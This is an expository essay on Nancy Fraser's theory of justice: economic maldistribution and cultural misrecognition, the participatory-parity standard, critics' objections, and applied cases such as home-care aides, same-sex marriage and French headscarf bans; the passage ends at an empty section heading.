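# Nancy Fraser on Redistribution and Recognition: How to Judge Claims of Injustice by Both, from Welfare Policy to Algorithms

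## The two kinds of injustice and Fraser's demand to address both

Nancy Fraser is an American philosopher at the New School for Social Research in New York. As a critical theorist, she does social philosophy to expose injustice and help people overcome it. Since 1995 she has argued that a just society must both divide resources, work and free time fairly and give its members equal standing in its culture and institutions. She uses "redistribution" and "recognition" as general terms for two kinds of remedy. Redistribution changes the economy, and recognition changes the cultural norms by which people rank or ignore one another. She calls the corresponding injustices maldistribution and misrecognition. In her view neither remedy can replace the other, and much of her writing deals with the problems that arise when people need both.

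Political philosophers use "recognition" to mean acknowledging or respecting another person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition* distinguishes this sense from noticing a fact (recognising a mistake) and identifying someone (recognising a friend in the street). The phrase "struggle for recognition" comes from Hegel. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor revived interest in the idea with a 1992 essay that called recognition "a vital human need", and the German philosopher Axel Honneth built a full theory on it. Both tie recognition to a person's healthy sense of self, whereas Fraser ties it to social standing. For her, misrecognition depends on the standing institutions give people, regardless of how those people feel about themselves.

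### The setting in 1995

By the mid-1990s the Soviet bloc had collapsed, advocates of free markets had regained their confidence, and many movements on the left had changed their demands. Fraser described this change in *From Redistribution to Recognition*, a 1995 article in *New Left Review*. People mobilised as nations, ethnic groups, "races", genders or sexualities more than as classes. They protested against cultural domination more than against exploitation, and they asked for recognition of their difference, where an earlier left had asked for a share of the wealth. Meanwhile, material inequality was growing in most countries, including the United States, Sweden, India, Russia and Brazil. People were unequal in life expectancy and exposure to toxins as well as in income.

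She called this mood "post-socialist". In a conversation published in 2009, Rockhill and Fraser's *Global justice and the renewal of critical theory*, she explained that she used the quotation marks because she was describing the common sense of the time, which she did not share, and that she considered herself a socialist. The end of communism might have freed democratic socialists from an embarrassment, but on her account it drained the energy from egalitarian movements generally, and many social democrats hurried to accept the market.

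Writers such as Todd Gitlin and Richard Rorty held that identity politics splits people into small groups and distracts them from economic questions. Taylor and others replied that redistribution that ignores difference makes everyone conform to the dominant group's norms. In *Social Justice in the Age of Identity Politics*, her Tanner Lectures at Stanford University, Fraser (1996) summarized the dispute as "it's the economy, stupid" against "it's the culture, stupid" and called the choice a false antithesis. The same dispute divided individual movements. Feminists who saw economic change as the remedy for male domination had drifted apart from those who wanted recognition of gender difference, and in American universities feminist social theorists and feminist cultural theorists kept their distance from each other.

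Fraser cited the United Nations' *Human Development Report* of 1996 for rising inequality but nothing comparable for the shift in political claims, so her account of that shift is a close observer's diagnosis more than a measurement. Her main thesis does not depend on it, though. Even if the shift had been half as large as she thought, there would still have been two kinds of injustice and a question about how to remedy them together.

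### Economic and cultural injustice

Economic injustice is rooted in the economic structure of society, and Fraser names three forms. In exploitation, others take the fruits of a person's labour for their own benefit, as when an agency keeps most of what a family pays for its live-in carer. Economic marginalisation confines people to undesirable or badly paid work, such as occasional night shifts cleaning offices, or keeps them out of paid work altogether. Deprivation is the lack of an adequate material standard of living, as when a parent skips meals to pay for heating. Fraser deliberately does not choose among theories of why these things are unjust, such as Marx's account of exploitation, John Rawls's fair distribution of "primary goods", Amartya Sen's equal capabilities and Ronald Dworkin's equality of resources, because a rough egalitarian understanding is enough for her purpose.

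Cultural injustice is rooted in how a society depicts, interprets and communicates. It too takes three forms. Under cultural domination, people have to live by another culture's patterns of interpretation, which are alien or hostile to their own. A child with a minority accent suffers it when teachers treat the majority's accent as a sign of intelligence. Nonrecognition makes people invisible in the authoritative practices of their own culture, as when two mothers enrol their daughter at a school whose form has one line for "mother" and one for "father". Disrespect is routine disparagement in public stereotypes or daily dealings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of police who pull over a Black man because he is driving an expensive car.

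Real cases mix the two kinds of injustice. The night cleaner may be an immigrant with an engineering degree that no local employer takes seriously. Fraser insists that norms are part of even the most material economic institutions, and that even the most rarefied cultural practices need material support. She keeps the distinction as a tool of analysis because someone who treats every injustice as the same kind cannot see when the remedy for one gets in the way of the remedy for another.

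### Four contrasts

In the Tanner Lectures, Fraser compares two political orientations. The politics of redistribution includes New Deal liberalism, social democracy and socialism, as well as forms of feminism and antiracism that look to economic reform. The politics of recognition includes movements that revalue despised identities and currents such as queer politics that reject fixed identities altogether. It is therefore a mistake to assign class to redistribution, and gender, "race" and sexuality to recognition.

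| | Politics of redistribution | Politics of recognition |
|---|---|---|
| What the injustice is | Exploitation, marginalisation and deprivation, with roots in the economic structure | Cultural domination, nonrecognition and disrespect, with roots in social patterns of interpretation and communication |
| What remedies it | Economic restructuring: transfers of income, a new division of labour, democratic control of investment | Cultural or symbolic change: higher regard for maligned groups, a positive value for diversity, or new patterns that alter everyone's sense of identity |
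| Who suffers it | Classes and class-like groups, which stand in a distinctive relation to the market or the means of production | Status groups, which enjoy less esteem, honour and prestige than others |
| What group differences are | Products of an unjust economy, which justice should abolish | Harmless variations that an unjust culture has ranked, or else creations of the ranking itself |

The two kinds of injustice differ in who suffers them. The victims of economic injustice are classes in Marx's sense, and the standard case is the worker who has to sell labour power to live. Cultural injustice harms status groups as described by Max Weber, the German sociologist who distinguished class from status. The standard case here is an ethnic group that the dominant culture marks as different and less worthy. The same people can suffer both kinds. Women are a class-like group in so far as they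 do most of the unpaid care work and lose out in employment because of it, and a status group in so far as the culture trivialises and sexualises them.

Most of the later difficulty comes from the row on group differences. If a difference is only the result of an unfair economy, there is no reason to value it. If it is a harmless variation that others have looked down on, justice requires celebrating it. If ranking people created the difference, it makes sense to dismantle the categories themselves. Depending on which account is right, a feminist might want to end the division of labour that makes women a distinct economic group, win respect for qualities that people call feminine, or question why people sort qualities by gender at all.

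### From class to sexuality, with gender in the middle

Fraser imagines a spectrum to work out which groups need which remedy. At each end she puts an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model that real groups don't have to match.

The exploited working class of orthodox Marxism is at the redistribution end of the spectrum. It exists as a group only because of its place in the economy. Its members must sell their labour power, and capitalists appropriate the surplus. Workers also suffer contempt, but on this model the contempt results from the exploitation, because ideas about workers' inferiority spread to justify it. The remedy is redistribution, not recognition of the workers' distinctiveness, because the aim is to abolish the class. Fraser considers the objection that a revolution might make everyone a proletarian instead of abolishing the proletariat, and answers that the group would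 lose its distinctiveness either way.

Fraser places what she calls a despised sexuality at the recognition end. On this model, gay men and lesbians live in every class and hold no special position in the division of labour. They are set apart by heterosexism, the authoritative norms that treat heterosexuality as natural and stigmatise the alternative. They also suffer economic harms. When Fraser wrote, American employers could dismiss them summarily, and the rules on family benefits, tax and inheritance disadvantaged them. She traces these harms to the norms, so changing the norms should end the maldistribution.

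How does one tell where a harm has its root? Fraser gives a usable test in a footnote to the 1995 article. An economic injustice against gay people would have its root in the economy if the division of labour assigned them a designated bad position and exploited them there *as* gay people. She borrows a comparison from the sociologist Oliver Cromwell Cox. The anti-Semite, Cox argued, wants Jews gone, by expulsion, conversion or murder; the white supremacist wants Black people to stay, as cheap labour "in their place". Homophobia in the 1990s looked to her like the wish to eliminate and not the wish to exploit, and so she placed sexuality at the cultural end. (Judith Butler, the theorist of gender, objected that sexuality is inseparable from gender and hence from the economy.)

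Fraser calls the groups between the two ends bivalent. Their members suffer both maldistribution and misrecognition, and neither is merely an effect of the other. Gender is her main example, and she examines each kind of injustice in turn.

On the economic side, gender divides paid work from the unpaid work of keeping house and raising children, and assigns most of the unpaid work to women. Within paid work, men predominate in better-paid manufacturing and professional jobs, and women in worse-paid "pink-collar" and domestic service jobs. Women therefore face forms of exploitation, marginalisation and deprivation specific to their gender. If gender were purely economic, it would resemble class and the remedy would be the same. Abolishing the gendered division of labour would end gender as an economic category.

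The cultural side of gender injustice is androcentrism, the authority of norms that favour traits associated with masculinity and disparage anything associated with femininity. Fraser finds these norms in divorce and custody law, medicine and psychotherapy, the legal construction of rape and self-defence, asylum policy and popular culture. The harms she lists include sexual assault and domestic violence, lack of control over reproduction, demeaning depictions in the media, harassment, and a marginal place in public debate. If gender injustice were only cultural, gender would resemble sexuality, and the remedy would be to raise the standing of what the culture devalues or to loosen the opposition between masculine and feminine.

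Fraser says that the cultural harms women suffer are "relatively independent" of their economic position, which is closer to an assertion than an argument. A thought experiment supports her claim. If men and women shared all work, paid and unpaid, equally from tomorrow, a court could still judge a battered woman's self-defence by a standard modelled on fights between men. Fraser also gives a historical example of the reverse, in which women gained esteem without any change in their economic position. This was the nineteenth-century "cult of true womanhood", which idealised the devoted wife and mother. The cultural and economic harms do reinforce each other, because androcentric norms shape the rules of the state and the economy, and women with less money and time have less voice in making the culture. This is a reason to address both at once, since either one, if left in place, can bring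 back the other.

"Race" has the same double structure in her account. In the economy, it separates menial jobs from better ones, and exploited workers from people treated as superfluous. In culture, Eurocentric norms privilege whatever people associate with whiteness. Those norms show up in police assault, media stereotyping, and discrimination in housing and health care.

### Nearly every group needs both

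The Tanner Lectures then take back much of the spectrum. Class and sexuality, Fraser now says, are bivalent too for practical purposes.

The ultimate cause of class injustice is still the economic structure, but contempt that began as a by-product of exploitation may have acquired "a life of its own", strong enough to need its own remedy. This contempt also blocks economic reform, because few people will vote to redistribute as long as they believe that a "culture of poverty" explains why the poor are poor. With sexuality, the ultimate cause of injustice is the order of status, but the economic harms are serious in their own right and also weaken the fight for respect. Coming out is harder for someone who may lose a job over it, and heterosexual allies run a similar risk if others take them for gay. The economic inequities may even be the "weak link", easier to challenge than the anxieties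 behind homophobia.

The 1995 article already conceded in its notes that real working-class movements have fought for the dignity of labour as well as higher wages. The lectures add that those movements often defined the worthy worker as white, male and heterosexual, to the detriment of everyone else. The 1996 lectures also loosen the definition of a bivalent group. The 1995 article required both injustices to be "primary and co-original", whereas the lectures require only that each have some independent weight, whatever its ultimate roots. Almost every group meets the looser definition, so the spectrum no longer separates groups that need redistribution, recognition or both, but shows the proportion of each that they need. Class leans to the economic end, sexuality leans to the cultural end, and gender and "race" sit nearer the middle. Fraser says that the exact mix has to be established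 empirically in each case.

Fraser's argument for the revision conflates two claims. The first is that a group suffers both kinds of harm and that neither will go away by itself. The second is that a movement must fight for both redistribution and recognition to win either. The second claim is about strategy, and it could be true of a group whose wrongs were purely economic. Only the first shows that justice itself requires both remedies. Fraser makes both claims for class and for sexuality, but much of her detail, such as the weak link and the frightened allies, supports the second.

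Another argument for addressing both kinds of injustice is that everyone belongs to more than one group. A gay factory worker would need redistribution and recognition even if class were purely economic and sexuality purely cultural, so the argument holds however one classifies each group.

### The dilemma, and why Fraser dropped the label

In 1995 Fraser thought that the two remedies worked against each other, which matters if most people need both. Claims for recognition draw attention to what is specific about a group, and sometimes help to create it, then affirm its value, so they tend to make groups more distinct. Claims for redistribution often seek to abolish the arrangements that make a group distinct, as when feminists attack the gendered division of labour. She called this the redistribution–recognition dilemma, in which people who suffer both injustices "need both to claim and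 to deny their specificity". She thought it explained why women's movements had swung back and forth between demanding equal rights and celebrating difference. In *From Redistribution to Recognition*, the version of the article in her book *Justice Interruptus*, Fraser (1997) still concludes that the dilemma is real and can at best be softened.

The Tanner Lectures drop the label "dilemma" as misleading. Fraser gave them in 1996 and revised the text before it was printed in 1998, which is why the 1997 book still has the older view. The dilemma rested on the generalisations that redistribution makes groups less distinct and that recognition makes them more distinct, and both fail. Welfare payments reserved for the poor are redistribution, but they mark out the people who receive them. Women who demand treatment as persons and citizens rather than as women are seeking recognition, but of a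 kind that makes the group less distinct. Fraser now sees a variety of practical tensions between particular claims, which arise because economy and culture are intertwined, so that a measure aimed at one affects the other. This makes the framework more useful to apply, because one can look for a tension in a particular policy and perhaps design around it, which would hardly be possible if the conflict were built into the two concepts.

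### The main texts

- 1995: *From Redistribution to Recognition* introduces the two kinds of injustice, the spectrum of groups and the dilemma. It also distinguishes affirmative remedies, which correct unequal outcomes, from transformative ones, which change the structure behind them.
- 1996: *Social Justice in the Age of Identity Politics* extends bivalence to nearly every oppressed group and replaces the dilemma with several tensions. Fraser also proposes a standard of justice, participatory parity: social arrangements must let all adults deal with one another as peers.
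- 2000: Fraser (2000), in *Rethinking Recognition*, warns that identity politics can displace claims for redistribution and can reify groups, that is, treat them as fixed and uniform. She sets her "status model" of recognition against the "identity model" behind such politics.
- 2003: Fraser and Honneth (2003), in *Redistribution or Recognition*, debate whether recognition alone can account for economic injustice. Honneth argues that it can. Fraser also softens her contrast between affirmative and transformative remedies, with an idea from the French thinker André Gorz: modest reforms that shift the balance of power and so make larger ones possible.
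- 2005: Fraser (2005), in *Re-framing Justice in a Globalizing World*, adds a third dimension, political representation, which concerns who belongs to the political community and has a say in it. A footnote in the Tanner Lectures had already allowed for obstacles of this kind, such as winner-take-all elections that leave a permanent minority without a voice.
- 2008: Fraser's book *Scales of Justice* includes the 2005 essay and develops its question of who counts when injustices cross borders.

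### The order of work

Together, the texts give a sequence of steps for judging a claim of injustice. Home-care aides, most of whom are low-paid women, can serve as a running example.

1. Sort the harm. Low wages and long hours belong to maldistribution. The belief that care is unskilled work which comes naturally to women, once it has settled into pay scales and job titles, belongs to misrecognition.
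2. Test the claim. The aides have a case if these arrangements keep them from dealing with other members of society as peers.
3. Decide whether the case needs two dimensions. Perhaps better pay would bring respect with it, or respect better pay. If neither would, examine the whole arrangement twice, once for its effects on resources and once for its effects on standing.
4. Choose a remedy. A wage supplement corrects the outcome; a change in who does care work, and on what terms, alters the structure that produces it.
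5. Check the side effects. A supplement might brand the aides as charity cases, and a campaign in praise of caring women might help to keep women in the job. Check too whether the campaign for respect is drawing effort away from the campaign for pay.
6. Settle who has a say. Some of the aides may be migrants without a vote in the country whose rules fix their wages.

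## Testing a claim of injustice by participatory parity

Sorting a harm shows what kind of injustice it would be, but not whether it is one. Night cleaners may resent their wages and a church may resent how schools teach biology, but a sincere grievance doesn't necessarily give them a claim on anyone else. Fraser tests such grievances by participatory parity, the requirement that all adult members of society be able to deal with one another as peers. She applies this standard to both resources and social standing, so a trade union and a religious minority have to argue in the same terms.

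### What a claimant has to show

Equal legal rights are necessary for parity but do not guarantee it. In the Tanner Lectures, Fraser adds two conditions. The objective condition is that people have enough material resources for independence and "voice". It rules out deprivation, exploitation, and gross disparities in wealth, income and leisure time. The intersubjective condition is that institutions' cultural norms express equal respect for everyone and give everyone an equal opportunity to win social esteem. An institution can violate this condition by exaggerating some people's differences or by ignoring differences that matter. Both conditions are necessary, and neither makes up for a lack of the other.

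A claimant has to identify an arrangement, show that it keeps her from taking part on a par with others, and show that it does so unjustly. To claim redistribution, the home-care aides might show that they earn too little to refuse an employer's demands, or that split shifts leave them no free evenings for tenants' meetings. To claim recognition, they would have to show that contempt for care work is built into a pay scale, a training rule or an established custom, not just that people look down on the work.

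Fraser (2007), in *Feminist Politics in the Age of Recognition*, contrasts participatory parity with the French law on *parité*, which requires parties to give women half the places on their lists for legislative elections. Her parity concerns whether people can deal with one another as peers, rather than how many of each group are present. She notes that some Communist countries came close to numerical parity while remaining very far from participatory parity. Participatory parity applies in labour markets, family life, sexual relations, public debate and voluntary associations, though it means something different in each, and it covers class, "race", ethnicity, sexuality, religion and nationality as well as gender. People need only have the possibility of taking part as peers. The Amish, a Christian group in the United States who live apart from the mainstream, may stay out of it if they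 wish, but they may not deprive their children of the skills they would need to join it as peers if they later chose to leave.

### Status or sense of self

Fraser's account of misrecognition is an alternative to one that starts from identity. On Hegel's view, a person becomes a self only by recognising others and being recognised by them. Followers of this idea infer that people whom the dominant culture demeans will come to see themselves in the same demeaning way and fail to develop a healthy sense of who they are.

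Fraser names two theorists, Charles Taylor and Axel Honneth. According to Zurn's *Identity or Status?* (2003), Taylor defends a liberalism based on judgements about what makes a good life, and he would let a state override some lesser individual rights to help a culture survive, such as that of French-speaking Canadians. Honneth distinguishes three forms of recognition, which Thompson sets out in *Participatory parity and self-realisation*. Love responds to a particular person's needs and gives that person self-confidence. Respect treats people as able to act autonomously and gives them self-respect. Esteem values what they contribute to society's goals and gives them self-esteem. For Honneth, a society is just to the extent that it secures these forms of recognition, because people need them for self-realisation, the full development of their personalities.

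Fraser looks instead at the norms that institutions apply. Her examples of misrecognition in *Rethinking Recognition* include welfare policies that stigmatise single mothers as "sexually irresponsible scroungers" and police profiling that associates Black people with crime. She stresses that such norms may be written into law, government policy or professional practice, or may only be long-standing customs.

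One reason Fraser prefers this account is that people disagree about the good life, and an argument from self-realisation binds only those who share the theorist's idea of it. Zurn agrees, though he thinks she misreads Honneth's intentions. Honneth wants his conditions for self-realisation to be formal enough for anyone to accept, but they still presuppose that individual fulfilment in this world is worth having, which some religious and philosophical doctrines deny. A monk who hopes to extinguish the self, for example, has good reason to object if the law takes away his vote, even though he has no reason to care about self-realisation.

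Her second reason is that a claim for recognition fails if it depends on a theory of how identities form and that theory turns out to be false. It would also be hard to explain what is wrong with humiliating someone who is too self-assured to mind. Zurn thinks the real strength of the status account is that it covers injustices the victims themselves do not notice. For example, a legal definition of rape that rests on stereotypes of female sexuality subordinates women even when few women see anything wrong with it.

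The status account also directs the remedy at institutions. For example, a court can strike down a profiling rule without settling what any officer privately thinks. By contrast, locating the damage in the victim's mind can easily lead to treating the victim as the one who needs repair, and locating the fault in the oppressor's mind seems to require policing what people believe, which Fraser calls authoritarian.

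Fraser's last reason is about esteem. She argues that everyone has an equal right to *pursue* esteem on fair terms, rather than a right to esteem itself. People esteem a great surgeon for something most others cannot do, and esteem that everyone received equally would be worth nothing. Yet a right to esteem seems to follow if people need esteem for an intact identity and morality protects the conditions of an intact identity. For Fraser, the terms are unfair where institutions downgrade whatever people associate with women, gay people or people of colour. She adds that such norms hinder everyone. A straight white man who becomes a home-care aide will find it harder to win esteem for his work than if he had become an electrician.

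The status account can miss some harms. Zurn gives the example of Italian-Americans, who still face demeaning stereotypes, though perhaps these are no longer tied to any structure that keeps them from parity. If so, they suffer no misrecognition on the status account. He warns that a culture's contempt can hurt people even where institutions are formally equal, and that a theory built to avoid psychology will overlook this harm. Fraser can account for some of these cases because she counts customs as institutions. Her account still excludes insults that aren't part of a pattern, but it is reasonable to call those harms without calling them injustices.

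Thompson has a "hunch" that parity and self-realisation are complementary goals. People with enough status, resources and voice to take part in many institutions can develop many sides of themselves, while men shut out of care work will find it harder to develop the capacities it requires. This is plausible, and Fraser could accept it, because her quarrel with Honneth is about what a claimant has to prove. Parity may well help the aides to flourish, but they don't have to prove that they aren't flourishing.

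### How identity politics can freeze groups

In *Rethinking Recognition*, Fraser adds a political objection to these philosophical ones. She warns that treating recognition as the repair of a damaged identity reifies the group's identity. A movement that does this needs a positive identity that the group can display as its own, and members then come under moral pressure to conform to it. Those who experiment look disloyal, and those who criticise the group's treatment of women risk being told that their criticism is "inauthentic". The resulting picture of the group is drastically simpler than its members' lives, and it usually suits whoever already has the power to speak for them.

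She also finds the theory inconsistent, because it starts from the idea that people form their identities in dialogue with others but ends with the claim that a group may define itself alone and that no outsider is ever entitled to disagree. The philosopher Anthony Appiah, whom Zurn quotes, similarly worries about the "scripts" that come with being Black or gay in public, and wonders "whether we have not replaced one kind of tyranny with another".

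The warning against treating group identities as fixed fits some movements better than it fits Honneth and Taylor. Zurn points out that Honneth's three forms of recognition include freedom from violence, which people demand as human beings, and equal rights, which they demand as citizens. Neither involves a group culture. Taylor defends the survival of particular cultures, but he also expects them to change through contact with one another, and he thinks each is owed only a presumption of worth, which closer study may overturn. So a theory of identity does not have to treat groups as fixed, though Fraser's approach makes this easier to avoid, because a claimant who seeks the standing of a peer never has to say what her group is really like.

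### When unequal standing is fair

A claimant must show that her lack of parity is *unjust*, because some people lack it for good reasons. Some philosophers have long made a similar allowance for economic inequality, which they consider fair when it results from people's own choices. Fraser uses cases to work out the equivalent allowance for recognition.

A society that devalues racist beliefs may make it harder for racists to take part as equals in some settings. She sees no injustice in this, because a racist identity consists partly in devaluing other people unjustly and because racists reject the idea of parity. Creationists, who hold that God created living things much as they are now, are a subtler case. A panel that allots research money or sets the science curriculum may discount their beliefs, because those beliefs contradict the meaning of the practice and parity for them would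 undermine it. Neither problem arises in health care, so a hospital that made creationists wait longer would wrong them. Gay people's identities involve no contempt for heterosexuals and no rejection of parity, and they do not undermine the possibility of sexual intimacy, so institutions have no good reason to devalue them.

Fraser judges a person's part in each practice separately, so a racist could lose his seat on a hiring panel but keep his place on the kidney transplant waiting list.

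She offers these reasons tentatively ("I presume") and says that someone still has to turn them into principles. In *Dynamic Injustice*, a doctoral thesis in political theory, Popescu (2018) doubts that parity can supply those principles. Racists usually complain that institutions favour minorities and treat people like them as inferior, rather than asking for respect for their racism, and this is a complaint about parity. Fraser can answer that the arrangements they want would deny parity to others. Popescu accepts this but thinks it is incomplete, because it shows why institutions must not adopt racist values but not why they may actively devalue them. The creationist case supplies part of the missing justification, which is that institutions may discount a belief where acting on it would defeat the purpose of the practice.

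That answer raises a further problem because people disagree about what practices are for. Opponents of same-sex marriage have long argued that marriage means the union of a man and a woman and that admitting other couples would destroy it. If a majority could simply declare what a practice means, the exception for creationists would excuse almost any exclusion. It is safer to ask how inclusion would affect the practice. A funding panel that gave creationism parity with biology could no longer select projects on the evidence, whereas allowing same-sex couples to marry leaves the marriages of husbands and wives intact.

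### Two remedies for unequal marriage

A law that reserves marriage for heterosexual couples fails Fraser's test because it builds into marriage the idea that straight couples are normal and gay couples are not. Fraser describes two remedies. The state could open marriage to same-sex couples, as the United States did nationwide in 2015. Or it could make marriage matter less by detaching entitlements such as health insurance from it and granting them on some other basis, such as citizenship. Fraser thinks either remedy would in principle put gay and straight people on a par, though there may be good reasons to prefer one.

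Armstrong and Thompson, in *Parity of Participation and the Politics of Status*, find this "rather too easy". Queer critics of same-sex marriage have pointed out that it strengthens the advantages of married people over unmarried ones, so it ends one inequality of status while supporting another. If parity must hold in every sphere of life, it is unclear whether opening marriage to same-sex couples satisfies it. If some inequalities may remain for the sake of removing others, Fraser needs to say which ones, but she doesn't rank them.

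The criticism is fair, though it doesn't refute her narrower claim that each remedy ends *this* misrecognition. In her 2007 essay, Fraser also gives some guidance by requiring reformers to check whether a measure against one disparity will make another worse. By that rule, the second remedy is better for anything that everyone needs regardless of whom they live with, such as health insurance. The rule is much less helpful for the ceremony and the title, which many gay couples wanted for their own sake.

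### The headscarf and the double test

When a minority seeks recognition for a practice that may itself subordinate some people, Fraser says it must pass the test twice. It must show that the majority's norms deny its members parity with the majority, and that the practice does not deny parity to others, inside or outside the group.

Her example is the dispute over whether Muslim girls may wear headscarves in French state schools. She thinks the first part is easy, because schools that banned the scarf had no similar ban on Christian crosses and so gave Muslims a lower standing. This comparison was out of date when the essay appeared in 2007, because a 2004 law had banned conspicuous religious symbols of every faith from state schools. As Popescu notes, the ban still burdens Muslims more than others. Few Christians consider wearing a visible cross a duty, so a rule worded the same for everyone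 can leave the inequality in place.

People mainly disagree about the second part. French republicans argued that the scarf marks women's subordination, so the state must refuse to recognise it. Multiculturalists replied that French Muslims themselves disagree about what the scarf means. They argued that if the state treats it as simply patriarchal, male supremacists get the sole authority to interpret Islam. Fraser finds the multiculturalists more convincing and thinks that allowing the scarf could even be a step towards equality between the sexes. She reaches the opposite verdict on female genital cutting because it denies women and girls parity in health and sexual pleasure.

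Popescu argues that parity does not decide the headscarf case. She thinks the case depends on the claim that the scarf is not necessarily a sign of oppression, and that anyone who accepts this claim will allow the scarf, whatever their theory of justice. She is right about parity, since Fraser needs a fact about the scarf that her standard cannot supply. But the second claim goes too far, because someone who thinks a secular state should keep religion out of its schools could agree that the scarf is harmless and still ban it. Fraser's test excludes that argument unless its defenders can connect it to someone's standing as a peer. It also excludes the reply that the scarf deserves protection simply because it is traditional, which narrows the dispute to what the scarf, or the ban, does to the girls.

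### Fitting recognition to the harm

These cases call for different kinds of recognition, which raises the old question of whether justice requires respect for what people share or for what sets them apart. Fraser refuses to answer it in general because she thinks the right form of recognition depends on what is keeping people from parity.

She illustrates this with elections. Under apartheid, South Africa denied Black people the vote and with it their common humanity, so the remedy was to give them the same right as others. But if everyone has the vote and a mostly Christian country holds its election on a Jewish holiday, observant Jews cannot vote without breaking a religious duty. Here the remedy is to take account of a difference and move the date. Fraser adds that justice requires this kind of recognition only if other remedies fall short. Keeping the polls open for a week, for example,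 might solve the problem without any reference to religion.

People burdened with a difference that others have invented or exaggerated may need to be freed from it. Sometimes the remedy is to draw attention to the dominant group, whose particular habits have passed for universal ones, as when an employer's idea of a normal career assumes a wife at home. In other cases the categories used to describe people's differences are themselves the problem. Fraser thinks this variety of remedies counts against any theory that makes recognition of one's distinctiveness a universal human need. Such a theory cannot explain why men and heterosexuals usually show no interest in having their distinctiveness recognised, or why women and African Americans have demanded it mainly when they saw no other way to parity. She attributes the theory to Taylor and Honneth, but Zurn objects that neither quite holds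 it.

The remedy must also change the norm where it operates. Fraser says that a norm in the law requires a change in the law, and the same holds for norms in policy or in the customs of associations. For the home-care aides, a public campaign of thanks would not fix the problem if a job classification is holding them back.

### How much inequality is too much?

The objective condition rules out "gross disparities" of wealth, income and leisure, but it sets no numerical threshold. Fraser says in a note that some economic inequality is inevitable and unobjectionable, but that beyond some threshold it impedes parity. She adds that where this threshold lies needs further investigation. Armstrong and Thompson point out that she still called the question open in her 2003 book with Honneth.

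This weakens the test most in the middle of the range. An aide who can't afford the bus to a public meeting clearly falls below the threshold. It is much less clear whether a nurse and a banker can deal with each other as peers when one earns ten times what the other does. A minimum income wouldn't settle the matter either, because parity is a relation between people. Everyone could live comfortably while a few were rich enough to dominate politics. The threshold may also vary with the setting, since an income gap that is harmless in a choir could be decisive in a lawsuit.

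Armstrong and Thompson also ask whether people must be peers at every moment or over the course of their lives. A medical student and a cleaner may have the same income this year, but only the student can expect it to rise. Fraser leaves this question open too. Researchers can still use her standard to look for the point at which having less money means having less say or less freedom to refuse. That makes it more useful than a bare objection to inequality, but a legislator who has to set a tax rate will also need some other principle.

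### Family life and neutrality

Fraser prefers parity to self-realisation partly because it should bind people with different ideas of the good life. This claim is most plausible for voting, courts and jobs, and becomes hard to sustain when she extends parity to family life and sexual relations. Blunden (2004), in *Nancy Fraser on Recognition and Redistribution*, raises the problem using the example of genital cutting. He accepts that the practice reduces women's participation in health and sexual pleasure, but thinks that once "participation" extends to sex, parity could itself become a sectarian idea of the good life.

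Suppose a couple believe that God made the husband head of the household. Fraser's standard allows them to live this way, since it guarantees only the possibility of parity. But the wife must be able to choose otherwise, so she needs money of her own or a realistic way to earn it, and a divorce law that does not punish her for leaving. Their daughters must learn whatever they would need for a different life, by the same reasoning as in the Amish example. The state may not write the husband's authority into family law. Couples who see this arrangement as the right order for every family lose a good deal under these rules and can fairly say that the standard is weighted against them, while couples who see it as one choice among many lose nothing.

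Fraser avoids this difficulty in the Tanner Lectures by claiming, more narrowly, that parity binds all who agree to abide by fair terms of interaction where people's values differ. Parity is then neutral among people who already accept one another as equals, and no theory of equal standing could offer more. Armstrong and Thompson still find a gap in the argument. Fraser holds that parity simply is what equal respect means, but John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin start from the same equal worth of persons and arrive at other principles, so a citizen could accept equality and reasonably reject parity.

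Zurn has a different reason for doubting that the standard can do without ideals of the good life. He cites disputes over single-sex state schools and over duties to future generations. Fraser considered a case about future generations in a 2001 essay, which Popescu discusses. In a society committed to protecting the environment, a minority with an "eco-exploitative" culture demands equal recognition. Fraser rejects the demand because granting it would deny later generations the material basis for a decent life. Her conclusion is attractive, but it requires counting people who do not yet exist as members of society, and the definition of parity leaves open whether they are.

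### Argument in place of calculation

Fraser says that citizens have to apply the test through democratic debate, not as a formula, arguing about whether existing norms impede parity and whether the proposed alternatives would foster it. In passages from the 2003 book that Blunden quotes, she says that theorists should measure proposals against the standard and rule out those that fail. Citizens then choose among the rest in light of whatever else they value, including their history and traditions. On marriage, for example, a theorist could reject the exclusionary law and leave voters to choose between the two remedies.

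Armstrong and Thompson reply that theorists will often be unable to say even which options are acceptable, because modern societies have no single status hierarchy. A Catholic woman may be the equal of men at school but not at work, and the equal of Protestants when she claims benefits but not when she looks for housing. A measure that helps her in one setting may harm her or someone else in another, and the groups keep changing. They conclude that Fraser underestimates how hard the standard is to apply, not that she should give it up.

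How serious this is depends on the case. We can see that barring gay couples from marriage denies them parity without a full account of status in the United States. With the headscarf, two careful people could apply the same test and disagree because they hold different beliefs about how it affects the girls who wear it. Evidence would help, and much of it would have to come from those girls, which is one reason to include them in the debate. Fraser concedes that a fair debate already requires parity among participants, so the account is to some degree circular. The home-care aides are in a similar position. They can document their hours and pay, but they still have to persuade the families who employ them, and the taxpayers who may have to contribute, that people who live on those terms cannot meet them as equals.

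## Asking whether one measure of justice would be enough

The home-care aides have low pay and low standing, but these may be a single problem if better pay would bring respect or respect would bring better pay. Someone who thinks every injustice follows one of these patterns does not need both of Fraser's dimensions.

Fraser judges every claim by one standard, participatory parity, but she doubts that all obstacles to parity are of one kind. In the Tanner Lectures, she examines two approaches that imply they are. Philosophers of distributive justice such as John Rawls treat social standing as one more good for a society to distribute. Axel Honneth argues the reverse, that how a society divides its goods expresses whom it recognises and for what.

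### Real reductions and verbal ones

Distribution and recognition are easy to merge in words. One can call respect a good and demand its fair distribution, or define every pay scale as a judgement about whose work matters. Fraser calls both definitions tautologies and thinks they can do harm by hiding conflicts. When a wage supplement brands the aides as charity cases, someone who counts both the money they gain and the respect they lose as "distribution" still has to explain the conflict, but no longer has separate words for its two sides.

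A real reduction would explain such cases with a single set of ideas. Fraser doesn't rule this out in principle, and in a note she sets four conditions for it:

- It must not treat cultures, or the differences between them, as fixed things.
- It must justify claims in terms that people with different ideas of the good life can accept.
- It must allow class and status to diverge, as they can in capitalist societies.
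- It must not assume that everyone shares a single pattern of cultural values and that this pattern runs through every institution.

The condition about class and status requires only that a theory account for people who are rich but despised, or poor but respected. Although the condition may seem biased because it is close to Fraser's own conclusion, a theory with one basic category could meet it if the category were broad enough. Fraser thinks theorists are more likely to extend a theory of distribution to cover culture than to extend a theory of recognition to cover capitalism.

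### Standing as a good to distribute

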